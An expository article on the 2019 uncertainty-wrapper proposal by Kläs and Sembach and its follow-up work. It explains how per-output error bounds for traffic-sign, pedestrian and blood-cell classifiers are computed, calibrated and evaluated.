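# Uncertainty wrappers for data-driven models: the 2019 proposal by Michael Kläs and Lena Sembach

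## Why an average error rate is not enough for safety decisions

An uncertainty wrapper is a software component that encloses a machine-learning model without changing it and gives each output an upper bound on the probability that it is wrong. The idea comes from safety engineering and concerns data-driven models, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from an engineer's specification. The usual example is a neural network that reads traffic signs from camera images.

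*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) sets out the concept and its mathematics. Michael Kläs and Lena Sembach both worked at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering in Kaiserslautern. Their seven-page paper appeared in the proceedings of WAISE, a workshop on AI safety engineering held in Turku, Finland, in September 2019. It came out of CrESt, a research project on embedded systems that cooperate with one another, such as cars driving in a close convoy. The German research ministry funded CrESt with about 15 million euros from January 2017 to April 2020, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *CrESt* page. Traffic signs came into the project because a car joining a convoy needs the current speed limit, which it may get from a network that reads signs.

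Kläs and Sembach claim that engineers can obtain statistically sound, case-specific uncertainty estimates for existing models. They illustrate the method with traffic-sign recognition; the experiments came in later papers. Springer sells the chapter, and only the abstract, one footnote and the reference list are free. The open descriptions of the method are in later publications by the Fraunhofer group, including a chapter in *Model-Based Engineering of Collaborative Embedded Systems*, edited by Böhm, Broy and colleagues (2021).

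### Why nobody can prove a sign reader correct

An engineer who writes a conventional brake controller can check the code against a specification. A sign classifier has no complete specification because nobody can write down which sign the model should report for each possible combination of pixel values, as the Fraunhofer group point out in the volume by Böhm and colleagues. A colour image of only 48 by 48 pixels can take about 10^16,646 different forms, while the standard German collection of traffic-sign images (the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark) holds a little over 50,000. The training algorithm has to generalise from the examples it has. Reading the finished network does not help much either, because its internal structure rarely follows human intuition, as Kläs (2018) observes in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI*.

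Research teams compare proof tools for neural networks in an annual contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Such a tool proves a narrow, formally stated property, typically that no small change to the pixels of one given image will change the label. The proof doesn't show that the original label was right, or that the network will label the next image correctly. Often the property is also false. In several of the traffic-sign problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a tool found a counterexample, usually in under four seconds. The 2019 premise that one can neither prove nor assume correctness in every situation still seems right for neural networks.

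### What the average leaves out

Without a proof, engineers rely on testing, and a test normally yields an average error rate. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) trained 25 networks on images of German traffic signs and averaged their predictions. The combined networks misclassified 68 of 12,569 test images, an error rate of 0.54%. People made about twice as many mistakes on the same task.

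Kläs and his colleague Vollmer used this figure as an example in 2018. They acknowledged that the accuracy was excellent, but added that a driverless car that ignores one stop sign in two hundred might still not count as safe. The main objection was that the 0.54% error rate is the same in sunshine and in fog, so a car cannot use it to tell whether the current image, taken through a dirty lens or against a low sun, is one of the doubtful ones. Haloi (2015), in *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks*, had reached 99.81% accuracy on the same benchmark, or roughly one error in five hundred signs, but a lower average does not resolve that objection.

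Operating conditions can have a large effect on the error rate. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues added nine kinds of defect to images of German traffic signs, including rain, haze, backlight, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. They drew realistic combinations from German weather records and street locations. Their network misread 7.89% of the resulting images, nearly fifteen times the 2012 figure, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the network and the data split were different. A change in lighting alone can cause even more errors. In an experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), standard classifiers for the ten largest classes of German sign got only about half the test images right when brightness differed between training and test.

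Engineers also have to measure which conditions are dangerous rather than guess. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a recent system missed 0.72% of objects in fog and 0.52% in clear conditions, but 0.34% in moderate rain and 0.27% in heavy snow. The paper's explanation is that cars slow down in bad weather, so the system gets more frames of each sign.

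The average error rate also describes only the test images. If the pilot cars gathered their pictures between May and October, the test set will contain hardly any signs half covered in snow, so the error rate won't show how often the model misreads signs in January. Even a perfectly representative test set becomes outdated because traffic signs change. Kläs notes that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 of them in 2017 alone.

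A car can usually choose how to respond to a sign reading. At a junction, it could compare the reading with a map, or slow down and take more pictures before acting. These precautions take time, and a car that took them at every sign would delay the traffic behind it. To decide when to use them, the software around the classifier needs an uncertainty estimate for the current image in time to act on it.

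### Three sources of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" here means only the probability that a particular model output is wrong. Kläs and Vollmer sorted its causes into three layers, which they drew as an onion.

The innermost layer is model fit. Even on clean, well-lit pictures, a classifier makes some mistakes because it has a limited number of parameters and training examples. It might confuse a sign type that had few training images with a similar one, even on a clear day. The test error on clean data measures this layer, and Kläs and Vollmer treat it as an approximate lower limit on the uncertainty that remains when the model is in use.

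The next layer out is input quality, which the early papers call data quality. It covers the added uncertainty when the input is worse than the clean test data, such as when there is rain on the lens or glare washes out the digits on a speed-limit sign.

The outer layer is scope compliance, the likelihood that the current input comes from inside the target application scope. This scope is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the model to work. Kläs treats it as a statistical population with limits in time, place and subject matter, for instance all valid traffic signs in Germany as passenger cars perceived them in 2016. A classifier trained and tested on German signs is outside its scope on an American road, even if the picture is sharp, and its German error rate is not evidence of how often it will be wrong there.

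Most of the machine-learning literature instead divides uncertainty into aleatoric (chance in the data, which more data would not remove) and epistemic (gaps in what the model has learned, which more data could reduce). Kläs and Vollmer knew this division but did not use it, because they thought its boundary was not sharp and they wanted categories that help a development team decide what to do. With their layers, a team can improve model fit through more training data or a better model. It can address input quality by testing with deliberately degraded images and adding sensors that detect the degradation on the road. A scope check can be as simple as comparing the GPS position with a border.

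Later work supports the first of these reasons. When rain blurs a sign, the resulting errors look like irreducible noise if the model sees only the camera image, but some of that noise becomes predictable if the model also has a rain sensor. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states more generally that the split between reducible (epistemic) and irreducible uncertainty depends on the class of model chosen. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that popular definitions contradict each other. They imagine a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two, one in which the answer is certainly yes and one in which it is certainly no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining candidates, but close to zero if it means the number of candidates left. They also cite measurements in which estimates of the two supposedly separate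 quantities had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice both numbers carried nearly the same information.

The boundaries in the onion model are also not sharp. Whether a snow-covered sign is a problem of input quality or of scope depends on whether the stated scope includes winter, and the line between model fit and input quality depends on what the team counts as clean data. But the team draws these lines itself and can write them down, so an inspector can check a given case against them. That is a fair reason to prefer them for safety work, even if it doesn't answer questions about the nature of uncertainty.

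### What makes an estimate good

A single uncertainty estimate is almost impossible to refute. If the wrapper estimates a 2% chance of error for an image and the classifier gets it wrong, the estimate may still have been correct. Kläs points out early on that uncertainty estimates, unlike single model outputs, can only be judged over many cases.

In bulk, two qualities matter. The estimates should match what happens, so that among all the images with an estimate of 2%, about 2% turn out wrong. This is calibration. They should also differ between cases, with high values for the risky images and low values for the safe ones, which is resolution. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, combines the two. Write $u_i$ for the estimated probability that output $i$ is wrong, and let $e_i$ be 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. Over $N$ cases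 the score is the mean squared difference, and lower is better:

$$bs = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i - e_i)^2$$

Now put all cases with the same estimate into one group. Group $k$ has $n_k$ cases, an estimate $u_k$ and an observed error rate $\bar e_k$, and the error rate over all cases is $\bar e$. The score then splits exactly into three parts:

$$bs = \underbrace{\bar e(1-\bar e)}_{\text{variance}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar e_k-\bar e)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(u_k-\bar e_k)^2}_{\text{unreliability}}$$

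These terms follow *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022). Variance depends only on how often the classifier errs, so no estimator can change it. Other authors call this term "uncertainty", which could be confusing here. Resolution grows as the groups' error rates move further from the average, and it can at most equal the variance. Unreliability is zero when every estimate equals the error rate of its group. The Fraunhofer researchers often report variance minus resolution as a single figure, called unspecificity, so that lower is better for every measure.

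The 2012 result shows why calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose a forecaster gives an error probability of 0.54% for every one of the 12,569 images. All the images then form one group with an observed error rate of 0.54%, so unreliability is zero and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But resolution is also zero, because the group's error rate is the same as the overall rate. A car that receives this forecast must either accept every reading or reject them all.

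Results from the same experiment make a better forecaster possible. Cireşan and colleagues found that setting aside the 1% of images about which their networks were least confident cut the error rate on the rest to 0.24%. So roughly 38 of the 68 errors were among the 126 or so images set aside, where the error rate was about 30%. The table compares a forecaster who uses these two groups with the constant one, and with a third who always forecasts 0.1%.

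| Forecast | Variance | Resolution | Unreliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54% for every image | 0.00538 | 0 | 0 | 0.00538 |
| About 30% for the doubtful 1%, 0.24% for the rest | 0.00538 | 0.00089 | 0 | 0.00449 |
| 0.1% for every image | 0.00538 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.00540 |

The second forecaster improves the score by about a sixth and, more usefully, identifies the images on which the car should be more cautious. Its unreliability is zero because its two estimates were calculated from the same images used to score them. The estimates would be somewhat off on new images, so a fair test needs fresh data.

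The forecaster in the third row understates the risk by a factor of more than five, but this barely affects the Brier score because the squared differences are tiny when errors are rare. The score also treats overestimates and underestimates of risk alike, although an overestimate makes a car needlessly slow and an underestimate may send it through a stop sign. Gerber and colleagues therefore report overconfidence separately, as the part of unreliability that comes from estimates below the observed error rate.

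Kläs and Sembach had already accounted for this asymmetry by defining a dependable uncertainty estimate as an upper bound on the probability of error that holds at a stated confidence level. At a level of 99.99%, if the procedure that produces the bound were repeated on fresh samples, the bound would be too low at most once in ten thousand times. The bound will therefore usually be higher than the true error rate, and the gap will be larger when there are fewer cases to calculate it from.

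## How the wrapper computes an error bound, with the traffic-sign example

Kläs and Jöckel's project poster, *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, gives three example cases. In one, a car is driving through Mannheim in rain of 7 millimetres an hour, and its sign classifier labels a camera image "speed limit 50". The wrapper gives this label an error bound of 1.7%. It computes the bound using signals that the classifier may ignore, such as those from a rain sensor and a GPS receiver.

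The wrapper contains four models. A quality model turns raw signals into quality factors, and a quality impact model turns those factors into an error bound for inputs within the target application scope. A scope model extracts scope factors, and a scope compliance model uses them to estimate the probability that the input is in scope. The wrapper then combines this probability with the error bound.

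### From the image to a leaf of the tree

For the Mannheim image, the quality model reads the rain sensor and outputs a level of precipitation. A factor doesn't always need its own sensor. Gerber and colleagues suggest, for example, that a second neural network could detect rain in the picture itself.

The quality impact model is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the factors, such as whether more than 5 millimetres of rain are falling per hour. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, and all images that reach the same leaf get the same bound. The slides by Gerber and colleagues show a simplified tree for a pedestrian detector. The detector failed in about 28% of cases overall, but its error rate ranged from about 5% to about 93% depending on the leaf.

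A tree like this is easy for an expert to check, but its estimates change abruptly at the boundaries between leaves. On the slides, a pedestrian at 11.450 metres gets an uncertainty of 16%, while one a millimetre further away, with everything else equal, gets 43%. Both figures can be correct as averages over their leaves, but the real risk is unlikely to jump like that.

Engineers grow the tree from training cases, each of which records the quality factors and whether the classifier was right. Groß and colleagues used CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree by repeatedly picking the question that best separates errors from correct outputs. They scored the candidate questions with the Gini index, which is $2e(1-e)$ for a group with error rate $e$. Suppose 1,000 training images include 80 errors, and a question about rain splits them into 200 wet images with 60 errors and 800 dry ones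 with 20. The index falls from 0.147 to a weighted average of 0.123. That drop is exactly twice the increase in the resolution term of the Brier score, so every question that lowers the index also raises resolution on the training cases.

The algorithm uses the training cases only to choose the tree's questions. It picks questions that happen to work well on those cases, so the training error rates in the safest leaves tend to be too low. Engineers therefore run a second set of cases, the calibration data, through the finished tree and compute each leaf's bound from the errors in that set. The calibration cases must not have been used to train either the classifier or the tree.

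The training and calibration data can have different mixtures of conditions. Gerber and colleagues varied the simulated weather evenly in the training data to give the algorithm plenty of examples of rare conditions. They sampled the calibration data from ten years of weather observations because the bounds have to hold for weather as it occurs in reality.

### Whether the image is in scope

The scope model reads the GPS position, and the scope compliance model compares it with the German border. Groß and colleagues also mention a less direct method, which measures how similar the current input is to the development data.

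The resulting probability has weaker support than the leaf's bound. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues point out in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) that developers can sample inputs from inside the scope but have no representative sample of everything outside it. Developers can therefore measure how often a similarity check raises a false alarm, but not what share of out-of-scope inputs it would catch.

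A GPS check is easier to justify, but it covers only geography. In their example, Kläs and colleagues assume that driving abroad accounts for half of all out-of-scope cases and that GPS detects 99% of those. The check would then catch 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases, but it would miss cases such as a redesigned sign inside Germany. The researchers accept that experts usually have to estimate part of the scope probability, and they want those estimates to be pessimistic.

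### Combining the two results

Let $s$ be the probability that the image is in scope, and let $b$ be the leaf's upper bound on the error rate for in-scope images. The chance of a correct output splits into two terms:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{correct}\mid\text{in scope})\,s + P(\text{correct}\mid\text{out of scope})\,(1-s)$$

Calibration data can support a value for the first conditional probability but not for the second. A footnote by Kläs and Sembach deals with this by assuming the worst, that outputs are never correct out of scope. The second term is then zero. Within scope the output is correct with probability at least $1-b$, so the uncertainty $u$ satisfies

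$$u \le 1-(1-b)\,s$$

For a hypothetical image with a leaf bound of 0.2% and a scope probability of 99%, this gives $1 - 0.998 \times 0.99 = 0.01198$, or about 1.2%. Most of that comes from the doubt about scope. Even a perfect classifier would get a bound of 1%, so collecting more calibration images would hardly help.

Kläs and colleagues apply the same worst-case reasoning to a component that detects stop signs. They want it to miss no more than 0.2% of the signs without a warning. If the chance of being out of scope is 0.05%, the error rate in scope has to stay below about 0.15%.

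The worst-case assumption often overstates the uncertainty. A red octagonal stop sign looks about the same in New York as in Mannheim, and a German classifier would probably recognise it. The wrapper would still assign the classifier's output an uncertainty of 100%, because the developers have no test evidence to justify a lower figure. That seems a sensible default for a safety component, but it is not a prediction that the output is wrong.

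### How many calibration cases a bound needs

Suppose $n$ calibration cases reach a leaf and the classifier gets $k$ of them wrong. The observed error rate $k/n$ may be low by luck, especially in a small leaf. The wrapper therefore uses an upper confidence bound for a binomial proportion, meaning the error rate behind a count of independent successes and failures. In its exact form, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, $b$ is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only $1-CL$, where $CL$ is the confidence level:

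$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{\,n-j} = 1-CL$$

With no errors, this reduces to $(1-b)^n = 1-CL$. At a confidence level of 99.99%, a leaf with no errors needs $\ln(0.0001)/\ln(0.998)$, or about 4,600, calibration cases to reach a bound of 0.2%. The counts in the table are calculated from the formula, not taken from the Fraunhofer papers.

| Errors among the leaf's calibration cases | Cases needed for a bound of 0.2% | Cases needed for a bound of 1.7% |
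|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 4,600 | about 540 |
| 1 | about 5,870 | about 690 |
| 5 | about 9,780 | about 1,140 |

Five errors in 9,780 cases is an observed error rate of 0.05%, a quarter of the bound. The bound is higher because, at such a high confidence level, it has to allow for the chance that the sample contained unusually few errors.

These counts apply to a single leaf. If only one drive in a hundred has the kind of rain that leads to a given leaf, a team that collects images in representative conditions needs about 54,000 to get 540 for that leaf. The chance of being out of scope also raises the number of cases needed. With the 0.05% chance from the stop-sign example, a combined bound of 0.2% requires about 6,100 error-free cases instead of 4,600.

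Small leaves get high bounds even when the classifier makes no mistakes in them. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 calibration cases per leaf and used a confidence level of 99.9%, so an error-free leaf of the minimum size would have a bound of 3.4%. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, allowed leaves of as few as 50 cases for some types of blood cell, at a confidence level of 99%, which gives an error-free leaf of that size a bound of 8.8%.

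It is not clear which binomial interval Kläs and Sembach used in 2019. Their reference list includes a survey of such intervals and a package for the statistical language R that computes several of them. The 2022 paper on stop signs by Kläs and colleagues is a better clue, because its limit matches the exact one-sided bound. For a bound of 0.2% at 99.99% confidence, the paper allows fewer than 149 missed signs in 100,000 test images. The exact bound also puts the limit at 149, while the simple normal approximation from introductory textbooks would allow 153.

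The choice between the normal approximation and the exact bound matters more in small leaves. When a leaf has no observed errors, the normal approximation gives a bound of zero however few cases there are, which would be dangerous in a wrapper. The exact bound stays above zero in this situation.

### The three cases on the poster

In all three cases on the poster, the classifier outputs "speed limit 50" and the confidence level is 99.99%. Only the GPS position and the rain differ.

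The first case has coordinates in New York and no rain. Its scope probability is zero, so the formula gives $1-(1-b)\times 0 = 1$ for any leaf, and the poster shows a bound of 100%. The second case is in Mannheim in dry weather and has a bound of 0.2%. The third is the image from the start of this section, taken at the same spot in 7 millimetres of rain an hour, and has a bound of 1.7%.

The poster does not split the two Mannheim bounds into a leaf bound and a scope probability, but by the formula, a combined bound of 0.2% requires a scope probability of at least 99.8%. A GPS fix can easily show with that much certainty that a car is in Germany. It is less obvious that it can also rule out redesigned signs and unfamiliar street scenes.

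The bounds alone don't show that the classifier is eight or nine times as error-prone in the rain, because the whole difference between them could come from the number of wet images. If the dry leaf had 4,600 calibration cases, the wet leaf had 540 and the classifier made no errors in either, the bounds would be 0.2% and 1.7%, as on the poster. To tell the two explanations apart, an engineer needs the error counts, which the poster doesn't give.

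The figures may also be newer than the 2019 paper. The free parts of that paper contain none of these numbers, and the poster cites work from 2020. The open chapter in the volume by Böhm and colleagues describes the same three cases as having extremely high, low and moderate uncertainty, and calls the example simplified. The example shows how the parts of the wrapper fit together, but it doesn't test the bounds, because it includes no set of images for comparing them with the classifier's actual errors.

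### What the mathematics guarantees

A bound such as "below 0.2% at 99.99% confidence" applies only to the classifier's average error rate over all in-scope images that reach a given leaf. For the combined figure to hold, the scope probability must also not be too high. Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee, for sets of possible answers, as Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues explain in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (2023).

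A leaf's average error rate can hide a subgroup with a much higher one. Suppose a leaf for dry daylight has 50,000 calibration images, 500 of which show signs with a sticker over part of the digits. The classifier misreads 50 of the stickered signs and 10 of the other 49,500. The error rate is therefore 0.12%, and the exact bound at 99.99% confidence is about 0.19%. The wrapper assigns this bound to every image in the leaf. The bound is correct for the leaf as a whole, but the classifier misreads 10% of the stickered signs, so a commuter who passes one every morning faces a risk about fifty times higher than the bound.

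Engineers can fix this by adding a quality factor that detects stickers. The tree could then split the leaf in two, with bounds of about 16% for signs with stickers and 0.06% for the rest. But the engineers have to think of stickers first, and raising the confidence level doesn't correct for a missing factor.

The calibration images must also be representative, but only within each leaf, which is an advantage over using a single average error rate. If a year brings twice as much rain as usual, more images reach the wet leaves, but the bounds in those leaves still hold. However, if vandals put stickers on more signs, the mix of images in the dry leaf changes and its bound may become too low.

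The binomial formula treats every calibration image as an independent trial. A camera takes many pictures of the same sign as the car approaches, and Groß and colleagues found that errors within such a series depend strongly on one another. Their calibration set contained nearly 110,000 images but showed at most 392 physical signs, because the images came from 392 series, each with 28 simulated settings and ten images per setting.

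As an extreme case, suppose an error-free leaf contains 200 images, ten from each of 20 drives past a sign, and the classifier always gets the ten images from a drive either all right or all wrong. The leaf then holds only 20 independent observations, so the correct bound at 99.9% confidence is 29%, not the 3.4% obtained by treating all 200 images as independent. Real errors are less tightly linked. A team can avoid the problem by using one image per drive, each of a different sign, but this makes the calibration set much smaller.

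Wrong reference labels are another threat, because they can hide the classifier's mistakes. Kläs and colleagues calculate that if one label in a thousand is wrong and each wrong label hides an error, the number of observed misses permitted in their stop-sign test of 100,000 images falls from 149 to 64.

The confidence level applies to each leaf separately. Groß and colleagues let their tree grow to a depth of eight questions, which allows up to 256 leaves, although pruning would normally leave fewer. With 256 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 23% at their confidence level of 99.9%, or about 2.5% at 99.99%. A team that wants 99.99% confidence in all 256 bounds at once can divide the permitted 0.01% chance of failure by 256 and apply the resulting stricter level to each leaf. An error-free leaf then needs about 7,400 cases for a bound of 0.2%, compared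 with 4,600 when the 99.99% applies to each leaf separately.

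## Tests of the wrapper's parts and its use in practice

In 2020 Kläs and Jöckel turned the concept into a procedure for building wrappers, using a pedestrian detector as the example. Engineers run an existing model on representative cases, record which ones it gets wrong, and then build, calibrate and score the wrapper's tree. Ideally each case is also labeled for rain, dirt and other defects. Where those labels are missing, *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* (Bandyszak, Jöckel and colleagues, 2021) suggests adding simulated defects to the images.

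Kläs and Jöckel used the components of the Brier score to see what each part of the wrapper contributes. Their poster lists four effects: scope checks reduce variance, clustering increases resolution, calibration increases reliability, and confidence limits make overconfidence less likely. It omits the sizes of these effects, and their directions are mostly what one would expect from the arithmetic.

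The sizes are more informative, and some can be calculated from later studies. In the pedestrian data of Gerber and colleagues, the tree's resolution was 40% of the variance. In the traffic-sign images of Groß and colleagues it was 10%, so rain, haze and the other simulated defects were fairly weak predictors of which images the network would misread. The pedestrian wrapper had stronger predictors, including the distance to the pedestrian and how much of the body was hidden.

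### Softer boundaries between leaves

Gerber and colleagues looked for a smoother replacement for the tree, whose estimates jump at the boundaries between leaves. They used the open-source driving simulator CARLA to produce images of pedestrians crossing a road up to 25 metres ahead, and ran the widely used object detector YOLOv3 on the images. This gave them about 1.2 million cases for training and roughly 400,000 each for calibration and evaluation.

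Gerber and colleagues compared the plain tree with five alternatives. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data, so that the jumps in their estimates partly cancel out. A fuzzy tree sends a case down several branches at once. In an example on their slides, a pedestrian at 8.76 metres reaches three leaves with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The leaves have error rates of 38%, 8% and 24%, which gives a weighted average of 27%. A soft tree works similarly but takes its weights from an S-shaped curve. The last two alternatives are averages of several fuzzy trees and of several soft trees.

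| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tree | 0.12176 | 0.12109 | 0.00066 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.11908 | 0.00646 | 0.11261 | 0.05918 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.13568 | 0.01252 | 0.12316 | 0.07617 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.13799 | 0.00407 | 0.13393 | 0.08611 |
| Soft tree | 0.16239 | 0.00001 | 0.16238 | 0.10664 |
| Averaged soft trees | 0.16279 | 0.00001 | 0.16277 | 0.10751 |

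The random forest had a slightly better Brier score than the plain tree, but the forest's unreliability was about 170 times as high. Gerber and colleagues concluded that this makes forests less attractive in many cases.

I would be wary of that comparison, because much of the gap could come from the way the components are calculated.

 The decomposition puts all cases with the same estimate into one group. A plain tree has only as many different estimates as leaves, so its groups are large. A soft tree gives almost every pedestrian a slightly different number, which leaves one case per group, and the "observed error rate" of a single case can only be 0 or 1. Resolution then equals the variance, unspecificity is zero, and unreliability takes up the whole score:

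$$\text{unreliability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i-e_i)^2 = bs$$

The effect can be large. A forecaster who gives every pedestrian the overall error rate of 28.3% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.203. Adding a different, negligibly small amount to each forecast leaves the Brier score at 0.203 but raises unreliability from 0 to 0.203 and overconfidence from 0 to 0.145, even though the change makes no difference to the car.

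The results in the table follow this pattern closely. Unreliability makes up practically all of the soft tree's Brier score and 95% of the forest's, but only 0.5% of the plain tree's. The overconfidence figures don't show whether the forest was well calibrated either. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the forest's Brier score and a different estimate for every case would have an overconfidence between about 0.05 and 0.10, and the forest's was 0.059. A fairer test would put similar estimates into bins and compare each bin's average estimate with its error rate. Gerber and colleagues do not mention binning.

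The total Brier score does not have this problem. By that measure, the fuzzy methods were 11 to 13% worse than the plain tree and the soft ones were about a third worse. Only the forest did better than the plain tree, and its lead of about 2% is small given that the researchers picked the best-scoring version of each method.

A better reason to keep the plain tree in a safety component is that each of its bounds comes from counting errors in a definite group of calibration cases. A blended estimate averages the bounds of several leaves, so it isn't based on a single group of cases, and the 99.99% confidence level does not automatically apply to it. Blending also makes the estimate harder to check, because an expert follows one path through a plain tree but may have to consider up to 256 leaves in a fuzzy tree of height eight.

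### Several images of the same sign

The basic wrapper assesses each image separately, even when a car has taken several images of the same sign. Groß and colleagues tested whether using the earlier images could improve both the reading of the sign and its uncertainty estimate. They used 1,307 series of German traffic-sign images, each with 29 or 30 images from one approach to a sign, and added the nine kinds of simulated defect. They cut each series to ten consecutive images for calibration and testing.

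To combine the readings, they took a majority vote over all images so far and broke ties with the latest reading. The vote reduced the average error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. By the tenth image, the error rate was down to 3.69%, partly because the sign also gets bigger in the picture.

The combined reading needs its own uncertainty estimate. The simplest rule multiplies the estimates for the individual images, so three images at 5% each would give 0.0125%. This would be correct if the errors were independent, but dirt that hides a digit in one image will probably hide it in the next. An "opportune" rule takes the lowest estimate in the series, and a worst-case rule takes the highest.

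Groß and colleagues proposed a second decision tree, which uses the ordinary quality factors and four new ones:

- the share of readings so far that agree with the majority
- the number of images so far
- the number of different labels the network has given
- the sum of the certainties (one minus the uncertainty) of the readings that agree with the majority

| Reading and uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
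|---|---|---|---|
| Single image, basic wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.00094 | 0.000007 |
| Majority vote, basic wrapper | 0.0498 | 0.00112 | 0.000039 |
| Majority vote, product of estimates | 0.0490 | 0.00565 | 0.0056 |
| Majority vote, lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.00152 | 0.00018 |
| Majority vote, highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.01002 | 0.0000005 |
| Majority vote, second tree | 0.0356 | 0.00101 | 0 |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others, because their majority vote makes fewer errors and that alone lowers the Brier score. Among the methods that use the vote, the second tree was clearly best. Multiplication's overconfidence was about 140 times that of the basic wrapper with the same vote, which rules it out for a safety engineer despite its respectable Brier score.

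The second tree gave its lowest bound, 0.72%, to 65.9% of the test cases. This was nearly twice the share that received the basic wrapper's lowest bound, which was more than twice as high. The calibration again treated the images in a series as independent. In the extreme case of full dependence, the second tree's lowest bound would be roughly 1%.

Most of the improvement came from one factor, the share of agreeing readings. It brought the Brier score down to 0.0370 without the other three factors, and together with the summed certainties it matched all four. A car can calculate this share without any extra sensor. Groß and colleagues caution that other factors may work better on other datasets.

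### Estimating scope from statistical distance

The scope model has had less testing than the tree. Groß and colleagues left it out because they defined all their images as in scope, and Jöckel and colleagues did the same in their work on blood cells.

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues developed a scope check that uses the images themselves instead of GPS (*Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, 2023). It extends SafeML, a method that compares the data a model receives in use with its training data. The software collects a batch of 50 images and extracts 100 numerical features per image from the last layer of the sign classifier. It reduces these to 11 features and measures how much their distribution in the batch differs from their distribution in the training data. One of the measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

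SafeML originally compared the distance with a fixed threshold to decide whether to trust the model. Farhad and colleagues instead fitted a curve that turns the distance into an expected error rate between 0 and 1. They fitted it on batches with a known mixture of correct and incorrect outputs, using images with artificial fog and frost. Then they rejected every test batch with an estimated error rate above 0.5.

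With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and the same kinds of defect, the check rejected 11 batches, all correctly, and missed one bad batch. With two kinds of blur not used in the fitting, it missed none, but 5 of its 13 rejections were false alarms. With another distance measure, 17 of the check's 23 rejections on the blurred images were false alarms. In a separate comparison, fixed thresholds missed at least 100 bad batches even after tuning, while the new estimates missed 15 to 29. These counts are rough, because the results for different distance measures imply different totals of bad batches in what should be the same test.

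A more basic difficulty is that the wrapper framework classes fog, frost and blur as quality factors. A German sign in fog is still in scope, so the experiment mainly tested whether the method detects bad images. A wrapper that used the result as its scope probability could count the effect of fog twice, once in the leaf's bound and once in the scope probability.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes a demonstration closer to the actual problem. In the first example, the estimate stayed between 0 and 0.11 for ten batches of German traffic signs and between 0.88 and 1 for ten batches of house numbers. The second example used a person detector trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, and tested on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The estimates were 0.01 to 0.15 for COCO and 0.43 to 0.47 for Cityscapes.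 These ranges clearly separate the two collections, but a system with the earlier threshold of 0.5 would have accepted every Cityscapes batch.

The estimates may still be right, since a detector may work quite well on pictures unlike its training data. But they are not the probability the wrapper's formula needs, which would be close to 1 for a batch known to be out of scope. The method also judges 50 images together, so it would suit a gradual change of surroundings better than one strange sign.

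### Applications to blood cells and vehicles

Flow cytometry is used to identify cells, for instance in blood. Laboratory staff stain the cells with fluorescent antibodies, and a machine passes the cells one at a time through laser light. The staff then classify the cells by drawing boundaries in plots of the measured signals. Jöckel and colleagues built wrappers for four small neural networks that do this classification, one for lymphocytes (a group of white blood cells) and one for each of three subtypes: B cells, T cells and natural killer cells. They had samples from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 recorded events per sample, and kept 34 samples for testing.

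For natural killer cells, the best wrapper used the network's answer and measures of how the cells cluster in the plots. Its Brier score was 0.00429, compared with 0.00511 for the simplest wrapper. For B and T cells, the clustering measures did not improve on the plain signal strengths.

The B-cell wrapper's resolution was about 95% of the variance, which is possible only if most of the network's errors lie in leaves where it is nearly always wrong. Because the network answers a yes-or-no question, a laboratory could reverse its answer in those leaves. The resolution may be this high because the staff draw straight boundaries through the same signals that the tree splits on, which would let the tree partly reconstruct the rule behind the labels. The tree could not do this for a sign classifier.

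Jöckel and colleagues also used the estimates to put a range around each sample's cell counts. The lower limit for lymphocytes is the sum of the certainties of all cells the network labelled as lymphocytes. The upper limit is the network's count plus the uncertainties of all the other cells. The ranges commonly contained the true value and tended to be wider when the network was further off. In at least one sample, the range was too narrow. The researchers suspect this is because cells from the same donor are not independent. The 2.3 million calibration events came from only 33 people.

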